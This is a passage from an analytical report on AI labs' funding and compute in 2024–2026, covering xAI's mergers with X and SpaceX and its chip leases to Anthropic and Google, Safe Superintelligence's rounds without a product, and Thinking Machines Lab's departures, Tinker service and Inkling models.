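In 2026 Grok lost ground, especially in programming, which had become the most valuable use of AI. Musk had first promised Grok 5 for the end of 2025, but it was still training at Colossus II in May 2026, according to the prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July instead. Reuters wrote in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had so far overshadowed SpaceX's own AI software (KSL, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*).

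### X, SpaceX and the stock market

Musk merged xAI with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on March 28, 2025. The deal let xAI reach hundreds of millions of people and gave it about 350 million new posts a day for Grok to search. X's owners received about 29% of the combined company. X brought $12 billion of debt into the merger, which Musk had already subtracted when he valued X at $33 billion.

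SpaceX took over the combined company on February 2, 2026, again paying in shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the merged company. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of both mergers, and no outside buyer tested the prices, though investors had bought xAI shares at a similar valuation a month before the second merger.

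Musk justified the takeover by saying that data centers would eventually move into orbit, where solar power is plentiful. A more immediate reason was that xAI needed cash. In the first quarter of 2026, according to the prospectus, SpaceX's AI segment (xAI and X) lost $609 million before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs, and spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings. At that rate, the $20 billion Series E would have lasted about seven months.

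SpaceX could not fund this for long either. In 2025 its satellite internet business, Starlink, and related services earned $7.2 billion by the same measure and needed $4.2 billion of that for their own investment. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, the company's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first three months of 2026, and it had $29.1 billion of debt.

SpaceX next raised money on the stock market, listing its shares on June 12, 2026, at $135 each. It offered 555.6 million shares, worth $75 billion at that price, more than twice the previous record for an initial public offering, set by Saudi Aramco in 2019. In its prospectus, SpaceX presented itself largely as an AI company. It estimated the total market for its products at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of this to AI, as Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* points out. Musk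 kept about 82% of the votes.

SpaceX's shares stood at $125.33 in early August, below the offering price, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). They rose more than 8% in October after the third-quarter results. On the same day, Musk called a merger with Tesla a "good idea" and said that both boards had formed committees to study one, according to Wheatley's *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2026).

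### The founders leave and Cursor arrives

Musk's co-founders left xAI while its ownership was changing. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024. Christian Szegedy left in early 2025 for a startup working on mathematics, and Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the engineering, left that August to start an investment firm. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of illness. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day or so of each other in February, about a week after the SpaceX deal. According to press reports, the other five had left by the end of March, leaving Musk as the only remaining founder.

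Musk said in March that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He may have said this partly to explain departures he did not choose. But he had reorganized the company and pushed people out, and Grok's weakness in programming gave him a reason to do so. The takeover also let founders who wanted to leave exchange their xAI shares for shares in a company about to go public.

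SpaceX then bought Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, a program for writing software with AI. Cursor had grown quickly by offering programmers a choice of models, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX first acquired the right to buy the company for $60 billion and would pay $10 billion if it did not, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. SpaceX agreed to the full purchase in the second quarter, and Cursor contributed to its revenue in the third.

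The price was over one and a half times all the equity xAI had ever raised. SpaceX got Cursor's paying customers and its records of which suggested changes programmers accept. Those records are useful for training a coding model. But Cursor's users can compare Grok with its rivals inside the same program, so owning Cursor won't make them choose Grok.

### Renting chips to Anthropic and Google

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, which had more than 220,000 chips. Musk had often attacked Anthropic in public, but Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than its supply of chips, and SpaceX had more chips than it needed for Grok.

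The terms grew within months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what the two companies told investors:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, from December |
| Most that Anthropic would pay in total | about $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End of the agreements | May 2029 | during 2029 |
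| When either side may first give 90 days' notice | after three months | after January and March 2027, under two agreements |

In June the payment covered about 325,000 chips at both Colossus sites. Anthropic's October figures do not include a number of chips.

Google signed a lease with SpaceX in June for about 110,000 Nvidia chips at $920 million a month. The lease runs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026), and payments over the full term would total about $30 billion. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice after 2026. Google called the deal "bridge capacity" for demand that had exceeded its expectations. Google also owns roughly 5% of SpaceX, by Bloomberg's estimate in The Straits Times, so it benefits slightly as a shareholder from its own payments.

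The prices suggest that chips were scarce. In June, Anthropic's rent worked out at $5.27 per chip-hour and Google's at $11.46, while a one-year contract for an H100 had cost $2.35 per hour in March. Newer chips probably explain much of the difference. If all of Google's chips are GB300s, each worth about two and a half H100s, Google pays the equivalent of about $4.60 per H100-hour. That is still well above the market rate for an H100, though the fee also covers memory, ordinary processors and other equipment.

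These leases greatly increased the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which the company has renamed Super Intelligence. The segment's revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier. It spent $16.44 billion on equipment and buildings that quarter. Both third-quarter figures come from the company's filing, as summarized in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The second-quarter spending figure is from Fortune (2026).

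| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.20 billion | –$6.36 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.82 billion | –$2.47 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.56 billion | –$1.26 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.56 billion | First profit | $16.4 billion |

SpaceX divides its third-quarter AI revenue into $538 million from advertising, which is X's business, and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines leases with Grok subscriptions and Cursor. But the filing also shows that one unnamed customer, "Customer B", supplied 34.5% of the whole company's revenue, or about $5.03 billion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, citing one person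 familiar with the matter. The size of the payments supports the identification, since they average $1.68 billion a month, between the rate agreed in June and the one due from December.

If Customer B is Anthropic, it alone accounted for two-thirds of AI revenue. SpaceX also rents chips to Google, which was paying a reduced fee during the quarter, and to Reflection AI, a younger American lab. In the second quarter, leases brought in $1.6 billion, and X and Grok, the rest of the segment, earned about $960 million. If X, Grok and Cursor together earned at least $960 million in the third quarter, leasing brought in between $5.0 billion and $6.6 billion, or 67–87% of AI revenue.

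This leaves $1.0–2.5 billion for everything else. Grok, Cursor, and X's subscriptions and data sales earned $0.4–2.0 billion in three months, excluding X's advertising. In late May, Anthropic was already selling at a rate of almost $12 billion a quarter.

### Competitor or supplier

xAI is the clearest case so far of money creating a new competitor. Inflection had a strong team too, and came within a year of the frontier before its money ran short. With about eleven times as much equity, xAI reached the front in July 2025 and held it for about a month, using chips that it had installed itself. Neither the methods nor the people were secret. What set xAI apart in 2024 was that it could put 100,000 chips in one building before most of its rivals had done so.

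Few others can repeat what xAI did, because Musk could raise money on his reputation and use one company to help another. Internal Nvidia emails later showed that in early 2024 he had Nvidia send X thousands of H100s reserved for Tesla. Those chips only moved between Musk's companies, but the buildings and power plants in Memphis and Mississippi were new. A cloud company that waited for the grid would not have had them running in 2024.

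The evidence from 2026 suggests instead that investors paid for a challenger to Anthropic and Google and ended up with one of those companies' suppliers. Morningstar argues that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX allowed to rent the machines that train it. It takes the leases as a sign that the value is in the data centers, whichever models run on them. The investment did increase the supply of computing power, but the established labs are getting much of the benefit.

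SpaceX's statements, however, suggest that the leases are temporary. Musk wrote in May that the short notice period was "our request, not Anthropic's". In June the company told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models. On this account, Colossus II came into service faster than Grok could use it, and the rent helps to pay for the next generation of models. Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, and Google has continued to build frontier models while doing so.

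Google can fund its models from other large profits, which SpaceX lacks, so the comparison between them is weaker than it looks. The later terms also make the leases look less temporary. Since June, Anthropic's monthly payment has more than doubled, and the first date for giving notice has moved from August 2026 to January 2027. SpaceX's managers expect cloud services to remain the largest source of near-term growth, according to S&P Global (2026). They are aiming for up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027, though they consider 15 more realistic. Even 15 gigawatts would be more than ten times what SpaceX had in mid-2026, and far more than Grok's present sales could justify.

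Anthropic can leave as easily as SpaceX can. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, both agreements would be over by about the end of May 2027. SpaceX would then have to use the chips for Grok or find new customers in a market where rental prices had already started to slip in November 2026. If SpaceX ended the agreements to use the chips for Grok, it would give up about $37 billion a year in rent while its AI division was spending more than $16 billion a quarter on construction and equipment.

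## Safe Superintelligence, 2024 to 2026: billions raised without a product

Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in the summer of 2024. The company intended to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. By December 2026, it had raised about $8 billion and employed about 50 people, but had released no model, product or research paper.

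Sutskever is one of the best-known AI researchers. He co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the present AI boom, and co-founded OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. In November 2023 he helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a researcher from OpenAI.

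### One goal and no products on the way

SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, which the founders chose to recruit the best researchers, according to Fortune (2024). They promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and no product cycles before it. Sutskever said the company would be "fully insulated" from the demands of a complicated product and from a "competitive rat race", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. SSI would spend on research the time and money that labs with customers spend on serving them, answering rivals' releases and building product features.

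By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure that SSI would go straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "maybe". He said the research might take too long and that people cannot really imagine powerful AI until they see it working. He expected a gradual release in any case, because the superintelligence he described would have to learn out in the world. He compared it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would reveal itself.

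### The case for new ideas

In the same interview, Sutskever said that AI researchers tried many ideas from about 2012 to 2020 to see what worked. After that, most of them followed one recipe, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Companies preferred this to research, he argued, because adding data, parameters and chips reliably gave better results, while research is a much riskier way to spend money. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that a hundred times more compute would transform what models can do.

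Sutskever considers poor generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations, the most fundamental weakness of current models. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each maneuver, while a model needs far more examples and carefully designed rewards. Evolution may explain part of the teenager's advantage, because our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years. But it is a poor explanation for how quickly people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever concludes that people have a better method of learning and that a machine could probably use it too, though he allows that this would be harder if neurons do more computation than researchers think, which he says is possible. He has ideas about the method but would not describe them.

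If the missing piece is an idea, a small lab has a chance. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and the experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are built, used no more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only because it kept working at larger scales, and that a lab with fifty ideas needs a lot of compute to find the one that will also keep working. Sutskever accepted the history but said that SSI had enough compute to prove its approach, though he granted that building the very best system takes more.

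The established approach has kept improving since then, as the best coding scores of April 2026 showed. This does not contradict Sutskever, who clarified after the interview that scaling would keep producing gains but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His prediction is vague and therefore hard to refute. But any method SSI has will need to beat much stronger models than those of 2025.

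### The rounds and the disputed total

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel | 10 |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (lead), Alphabet, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Lightspeed | about 20 |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, as reported | Undisclosed | Nvidia | about 50 |

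SSI's *Updates* (2025) lists the investors in the first round, and Cointelegraph's *Ex-OpenAI chief scientist raises $1B for startup with only 10 employees* gives the valuation and headcount. The round brought in $100 million per employee. One of the investors, NFDG, was Gross's own investment partnership. If the $5 billion valuation included the new money, the investors bought a fifth of the company, so the valuation may mostly reflect how much Sutskever wanted to spend on chips.

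That explanation does not work for the second round. SSI could have raised $2 billion by selling a fifth of itself at a $10 billion valuation. Instead, it sold about 6% at a $32 billion valuation, seven months after the first round and with nothing more to show the public. Greenoaks alone invested $500 million, according to Computing's *Alphabet and Nvidia back Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence*. Investors may have seen promising results in private, or they may have been competing for a share in Sutskever's next discovery.

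Nvidia called its investment in July 2026 "substantial" and gave no figure. Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, attributed the $5 billion figure to a person briefed on the deal. Bloomberg had reported the same amount earlier.

The three rounds add up to about $8 billion. Sutskever, who was in a position to know, told Patel in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion, and Nvidia has since added $5 billion. On the day of the Nvidia deal, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cited a total of "more than $7 billion" from the data company PitchBook. The most likely explanation is that PitchBook left out Nvidia's new money and overstated the 2025 round. TipRanks' *Alphabet, Nvidia Bet on OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever’s $32B AI Startup* put that round at $6 billion, which would make the total $7 billion with the $1 billion from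 2024, and $12 billion with Nvidia's investment.

### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. According to Sutskever, the offer came while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and he turned it down, but Gross, then chief executive, "in some sense said yes". Gross left on June 29 and joined Meta's new AI group. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. Sutskever wrote to staff and investors that SSI was "flattered" by the interest but wanted to see its work through.

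Patel asked why a co-founder would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that joining Meta had let Gross turn much of his wealth into cash, and that nobody else from SSI had gone with him. Gross's departure is weak evidence about the research because the technical team had always reported to Sutskever. SSI continued operating after losing one executive to Meta, whereas Microsoft had pursued almost all of Inflection's team.

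### From Google's chips to Nvidia's

In April 2025 Google's cloud division agreed to supply SSI with TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in SSI the same month. This made one of SSI's strongest rivals both a shareholder and a chip supplier. SSI relied mainly on TPUs until the summer of 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

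Nvidia and SSI announced a long-term partnership on July 27, 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). SSI gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future hardware. SSI promised to "10x our compute in the next 12 months", explaining that "our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026). Much of the $5 billion will probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips.

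The SSI announcement describes a tenfold increase in computing power but gives neither a starting point nor a target, while Nvidia's similar agreement with Thinking Machines Lab specifies at least one gigawatt. The price allows a rough estimate. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $5 billion rents about 228,000 H100s for a year. If that is what SSI will have after growing tenfold, it started with about 23,000, close to the size of the cluster that Inflection planned in 2023. The actual number could be higher, since Vera Rubin systems provide more computing power per dollar and SSI could borrow against them as xAI did. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts in 2028. With as many chips per megawatt as Mistral's site near Paris, that would also be about 230,000 H100-equivalents.

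A starting point of 23,000 is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's statement to Patel that SSI's research compute was "really not that small". He reasoned that other labs raise far more but use much of their compute to serve customers, and that much of their research goes into product features. But OpenAI kept half of its compute for research in 2025, and Epoch AI's figures put that half at the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s, nearly forty times the estimate for SSI. Sutskever also argued that OpenAI divides its research among many projects, but OpenAI would have to split its research compute equally among about forty projects for SSI to match it on any one of them.

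### The model that did not appear in August

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On August 25, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had received access to a new model, which he did not name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) collected these hints, along with a commentator's unverified rumor that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends.

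Within a day, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) made the story more definite. It described a system that changes its own parameters while reading a document, and predicted a launch by early the following week. It also quoted a Toronto researcher who had tried a secretive company's model and was amazed by how much information it had about him, though he did not name the company either. The main reason to link Casado's post to SSI was that his firm is an investor there, but it has also backed Mistral and xAI.

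By early December SSI had neither launched a model nor published anything about one, and nobody had shown that the model Casado tried came from SSI. In the autumn, FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) put the chance of any public release or announcement in 2026 at 8%, down from 38% in August. It gave a 42% chance that SSI would show the public nothing before the end of 2028.

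### Judging a lab that publishes nothing

SSI's founders said at the start that they would not release anything early, so the company's silence is weak evidence of how well its research is going. Better evidence would be something much more likely to happen if the research were succeeding than if it were failing.

Nvidia's investment is the closest thing to outside evidence that SSI's research is promising, because Nvidia says it invested after getting "rare access" to that research, and few outsiders are better able to judge it. But the deal came together within weeks, and Nvidia also gains a large customer that had been using Google's chips, so it could do reasonably well even if SSI's ideas fail. Semafor suggests that Nvidia was paying for a customer, and doubts SSI's claims because breakthroughs in AI rarely happen in secret.

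SSI's staff know more about its work than any investor does. Sutskever and Levy have stayed, and the team has grown from ten people to about fifty. If the experiments were plainly failing, some staff would probably have left for labs that could pay them well. SSI does not publish a staff list, so it is unclear how many have left.

SSI could settle much of the question without revealing its method by letting an outside evaluator test a model privately and publish the scores. If Sutskever is right about generalization, the model should learn an unfamiliar subject from far fewer examples than rival models need. The evaluator could start with the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, on which Grok 4 did well in 2025. Sutskever told Patel that he had come to think it more important to show people AI as it develops, but a year later SSI has not shown the public any.

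SSI currently fails the capability test for a serious competitor because no independent results exist. It may have an excellent model in private, but if that possibility were enough, any secretive lab with a famous founder would pass.

SSI probably had well under 100,000 H100-equivalents when it signed the Nvidia deal, and could pass that number in 2027. Continuing to pay for them will be harder, because Nvidia's $5 billion would rent that many for only a little over two years, with nothing left for salaries. Sutskever forecast that the kind of AI he wants to build would take 5 to 20 years, so SSI will need to raise more money or start selling something well before then.

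SSI does best on independence. Sutskever runs the company, he refused to sell it to Meta, and the move to Nvidia makes him less dependent on Google. Nvidia is now a large shareholder and the main source of new chips, but SSI has used TPUs before and could presumably return to them. Nobody outside the company knows how the votes or board seats are divided. SSI also faces some commercial pressure even without customers. Globes wrote in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product.

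## Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 and 2026: a $2 billion seed round, departures and open models

Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion and sells nothing. Thinking Machines Lab, whose founders also came mostly from OpenAI, raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025 and was selling a product by that October. By November 2026 it had released four models of its own, but it had lost three of its six co-founders and was still trying to complete a second large round.

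### The team and the seed round

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and ran the company for a few days in November 2023 after the board removed Sam Altman. She left in September 2024 and started Thinking Machines in San Francisco the following February. Twenty colleagues went with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

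Her co-founders had done much of the work that made OpenAI famous. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, had co-founded OpenAI and led the reinforcement learning work behind ChatGPT. Barret Zoph had run post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and Lilian Weng had led safety research. Luke Metz had worked on ChatGPT, and Andrew Tulloch had spent more than a decade at Meta before joining OpenAI.

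In June 2025 the company raised close to $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). Accel and Conviction Partners also invested. Wikiwand's *Thinking Machines Lab* also lists the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, the network equipment maker Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street as investors. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* adds the software company ServiceNow and the government of Albania, Murati's native country.

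The post-money valuation was $12 billion, so the investors got a sixth of the company. As in SSI's first round, the valuation may mostly reflect how much the team wanted to spend.

Murati kept unusual control of the company. According to press reports from 2025, her vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares, and the team agreed to let her cast those votes. Neither investors nor her co-founders could force her to sell the company.

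### Tinker

The lab released its first product, Tinker, a service for fine-tuning, or adapting, existing models, in October 2025. According to Sacra, customers supply the data and write the training program, and Tinker runs the computation on remote machines. Customers can therefore decide how the model learns without managing a cluster of chips.

A customer's program can run on an ordinary computer. It sends Tinker a batch of examples, and Tinker runs them through the model and calculates how to adjust it. A second command applies the adjustment. The program can then get answers from the adjusted model, score them and use the scores in the next round.

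Tinker keeps costs down with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The parameters are stored in large tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. To correct it, the method trains two narrow tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, and multiplies them together. These hold 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Several customers can then share one copy of the large model, each with their own correction.

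Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley were among the first users of Tinker, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Business customers followed, including the hedge fund Bridgewater, which uses Tinker to improve models on financial tasks, according to Fortune's *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026). The forecasting company Mantic wanted a model trained specifically to forecast. It would replace the off-the-shelf model that the best forecasting systems combined with software for gathering relevant news, as Mantic explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*.

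The prices suggest healthy margins but a small business. Training Inkling 2 Small, the lab's model of November 2026, costs customers $1.50 per million tokens for texts of up to 64,000 tokens and $3 for longer ones, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The model has 17 billion active parameters, so the usual formula for training compute gives about 10¹⁷ operations per million tokens, or $0.18 of chip time. The lower price is about eight times that, but the difference also has to cover idle chips, engineers and software.

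A company with 100 million tokens of its own documents would pay only $150 to train a model on them once with Tinker. At that price, Tinker would have to process 667 trillion tokens a year to earn $1 billion from training. That is about fifteen times as many tokens as the lab used to train its first large model. The lab also charges for running models, at $1 per million tokens generated. It does not publish its revenue.

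### Who left, and how many

Meta first tried to buy the whole company. Mark Zuckerberg offered about $1 billion and Murati refused, according to The Next Web (2026). That price is hard to believe, because investors valued the company at ten times as much in the summer of 2025. It may have been confused with the sums Meta was offering individual researchers. Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, for a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta had disputed that figure when the press first reported it.

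OpenAI hired three more members of the founding team in January 2026: Metz, the researcher Sam Schoenholz, and Zoph, who was then chief technology officer. An OpenAI executive said the move had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Murati said the company had parted ways with Zoph. She replaced him with Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models. Two more people left the same week, and OpenAI hired one of them.

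Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes a dispute over who should run the technical work. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz told Murati that they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that Zoph have the final say on technical decisions. She replied that she was unhappy with his productivity. The three had already discussed joining OpenAI or Meta together. Murati had enough votes to win such a dispute inside the company, but she could not stop the three from leaving.

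In March, Meta hired Joshua Gross, the engineer who built Tinker. Startup employees usually receive their first block of shares after a year, so spring 2026 was a natural time for the original staff to leave.

A Business Insider review of LinkedIn profiles in May 2026 found that 13 of Thinking Machines Lab's 42 founding members had left, including three of the six co-founders. Meta had hired seven of the 13, OpenAI five and xAI one. In November, Стаценко (2026) wrote in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left, but that figure comes from the review and is true only of the founding team. The American Bazaar, which also reports the count, adds that the company had meanwhile more than quadrupled in size to over 150 people, so the 13 equal less than a tenth of its staff. The review did not count later hires who had left, so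 the total number of departures is unknown.

The lab has also recruited from its rivals. It has hired more people from Meta than from any other employer, according to a TechCrunch count cited in *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*. Chintala had spent 11 years at Meta. But Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI within a year of the lab's founding, as one would expect if the money were mainly moving researchers between labs.

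In November 2025, when its only product was a month old, the lab was seeking up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars in new*. Investors grew uneasy after the January departures, and the talks ended without a deal. No investor has publicly explained why, and the valuation, more than four times that of the previous summer, may have been too high even without the departures.

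### Inkling

Schulman had said in 2025 that the lab would release its own models in 2026, and it did so six months after losing its chief technology officer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), published on July 15, introduces an open-weight model that the lab trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. It accepts up to a million tokens at once, and users can choose how long it reasons before answering.

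Thinking Machines Lab wrote that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and presented it as a good base for customization. To demonstrate this, the lab asked Inkling to train itself never to use the letter "e", which instructions alone cannot reliably achieve. Inkling wrote a plan, a test and some training examples, ran the training on Tinker and loaded the new version of itself.

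For a comparison with other labs, Thinking Machines cites Design Arena, a site where people judge pairs of web apps without knowing which model built them. These are some of the ratings from July:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 1333 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 1329 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | Open | 1275 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceX | Closed | 1271 |
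| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 1260 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | Open | 1257 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | Closed | 1254 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Open | 1249 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 1212 |

If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the 76-point gap between Inkling and Claude Sonnet 5 means judges would prefer Sonnet's app about 61% of the time. Inkling would win almost half the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released eight months earlier. On this test, a lab with 150 people was within a year of the frontier. The test covers only web development, though, and the lab chose which results to display.

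Thinking Machines does not plan to make money from Inkling directly, according to Fortune. The company uses the model to attract customers to Tinker, which previously depended on other companies' open models. Meta, once the leading American developer of open models, has turned toward closed ones, and most of the strong alternatives are Chinese, so an American customer who wants an open model for political or legal reasons has few choices. But anyone can download Inkling and fine-tune it elsewhere, so Tinker still has to compete on price and convenience.

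### What Inkling cost

The lab has published both numbers that the cost formula needs:

6 × 41 billion active parameters × 45 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

On H100s running at 40% of peak speed, Inkling's training run would take 7.8 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $19.5 million, or about 1% of the $2 billion the lab had raised. The run's compute is about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained four years earlier. Inkling is a much better model because researchers have since learned to use compute more efficiently.

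The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on its scores. If including it doubled the compute, the total cost would be only 2% of the seed round.

With the ratios Denain and Wu found at OpenAI and MiniMax, a $19.5 million run implies total research compute of $86–203 million, including experiments and failed attempts. The upper figure is also plausible because a startup usually has to rent its chips for at least a year. Ten thousand H100s would finish the run in 33 days, but renting them for a year would cost $219 million.

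US visa filings from early 2025 show base pay of $450,000 to $500,000 for four of the lab's technical employees. If all 150 people earned about that much, the lab would spend roughly $70 million a year on base pay. Two years of base pay plus the highest estimate for research compute would come to about $340 million, a sixth of the seed round. The lab also has to pay for data, the chips that run Tinker, and other research, such as the "interaction model" it previewed in the spring of 2026, which is meant to follow the pauses and interruptions of a normal conversation.

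That probably left the lab with a good deal of its $2 billion when it released Inkling, though it has not published its accounts. It needs the money for larger models. By the same estimates, training xAI's Grok 3 took about 25 times as much compute as training Inkling and cost $500 million. With the same ratios for experiments, a project of that size would need $2.2–5.2 billion of research compute. That is more than the whole seed round, which could have paid for several models like Inkling.

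### Smaller and better models

So far the lab has mostly built smaller models instead. Two weeks after the first release, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) presented a model with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, that performs about as well as Inkling at little more than a quarter of the size. If the lab trained it on as many tokens as Inkling, the training run cost less than $6 million.

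The second generation began on November 5 with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Thinking Machines Lab credits the improvement to more efficient pre-training and a large run of reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). On many of these, a second model graded how Inkling had approached the problem as well as whether its code worked. The reinforcement learning took nine days, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*.

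The lab compared Inkling 2 Small mainly with other open-weight models. On FrontierCode 2.0, a difficult programming benchmark, it scored 25.4%, behind DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (28.5%) but ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (17.3%) and Meta's Muse Spark Open (7.6%). It beat Meta's model on all five coding tests for which the lab gave both scores. Meta had by then hired seven of the lab's founding members.

One test, which also included the leading closed models, gives each model ten hours to write fast low-level programs for graphics chips. Of 69 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 on average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60, Inkling 2 Small about 54 and Mistral's newer Large 4 about 50. Inkling 2 Small trailed the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not by much for a model that uses only 17 billion parameters at a time.

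Unlike its predecessors, Inkling 2 Small was at first available only through Tinker, because the lab wanted outside experts to finish testing the model's safety before it released the weights. It planned to release them a week later under a license that allows almost any use.

On November 20 Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of a much smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini (*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives its size as about 26 billion parameters, with 3 billion active, so it can run on a laptop. The model passes each token through its middle layers three times, which lets it do more reasoning without storing more parameters. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 48.2%, against 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small.

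### A gigawatt of chips and an unfinished round

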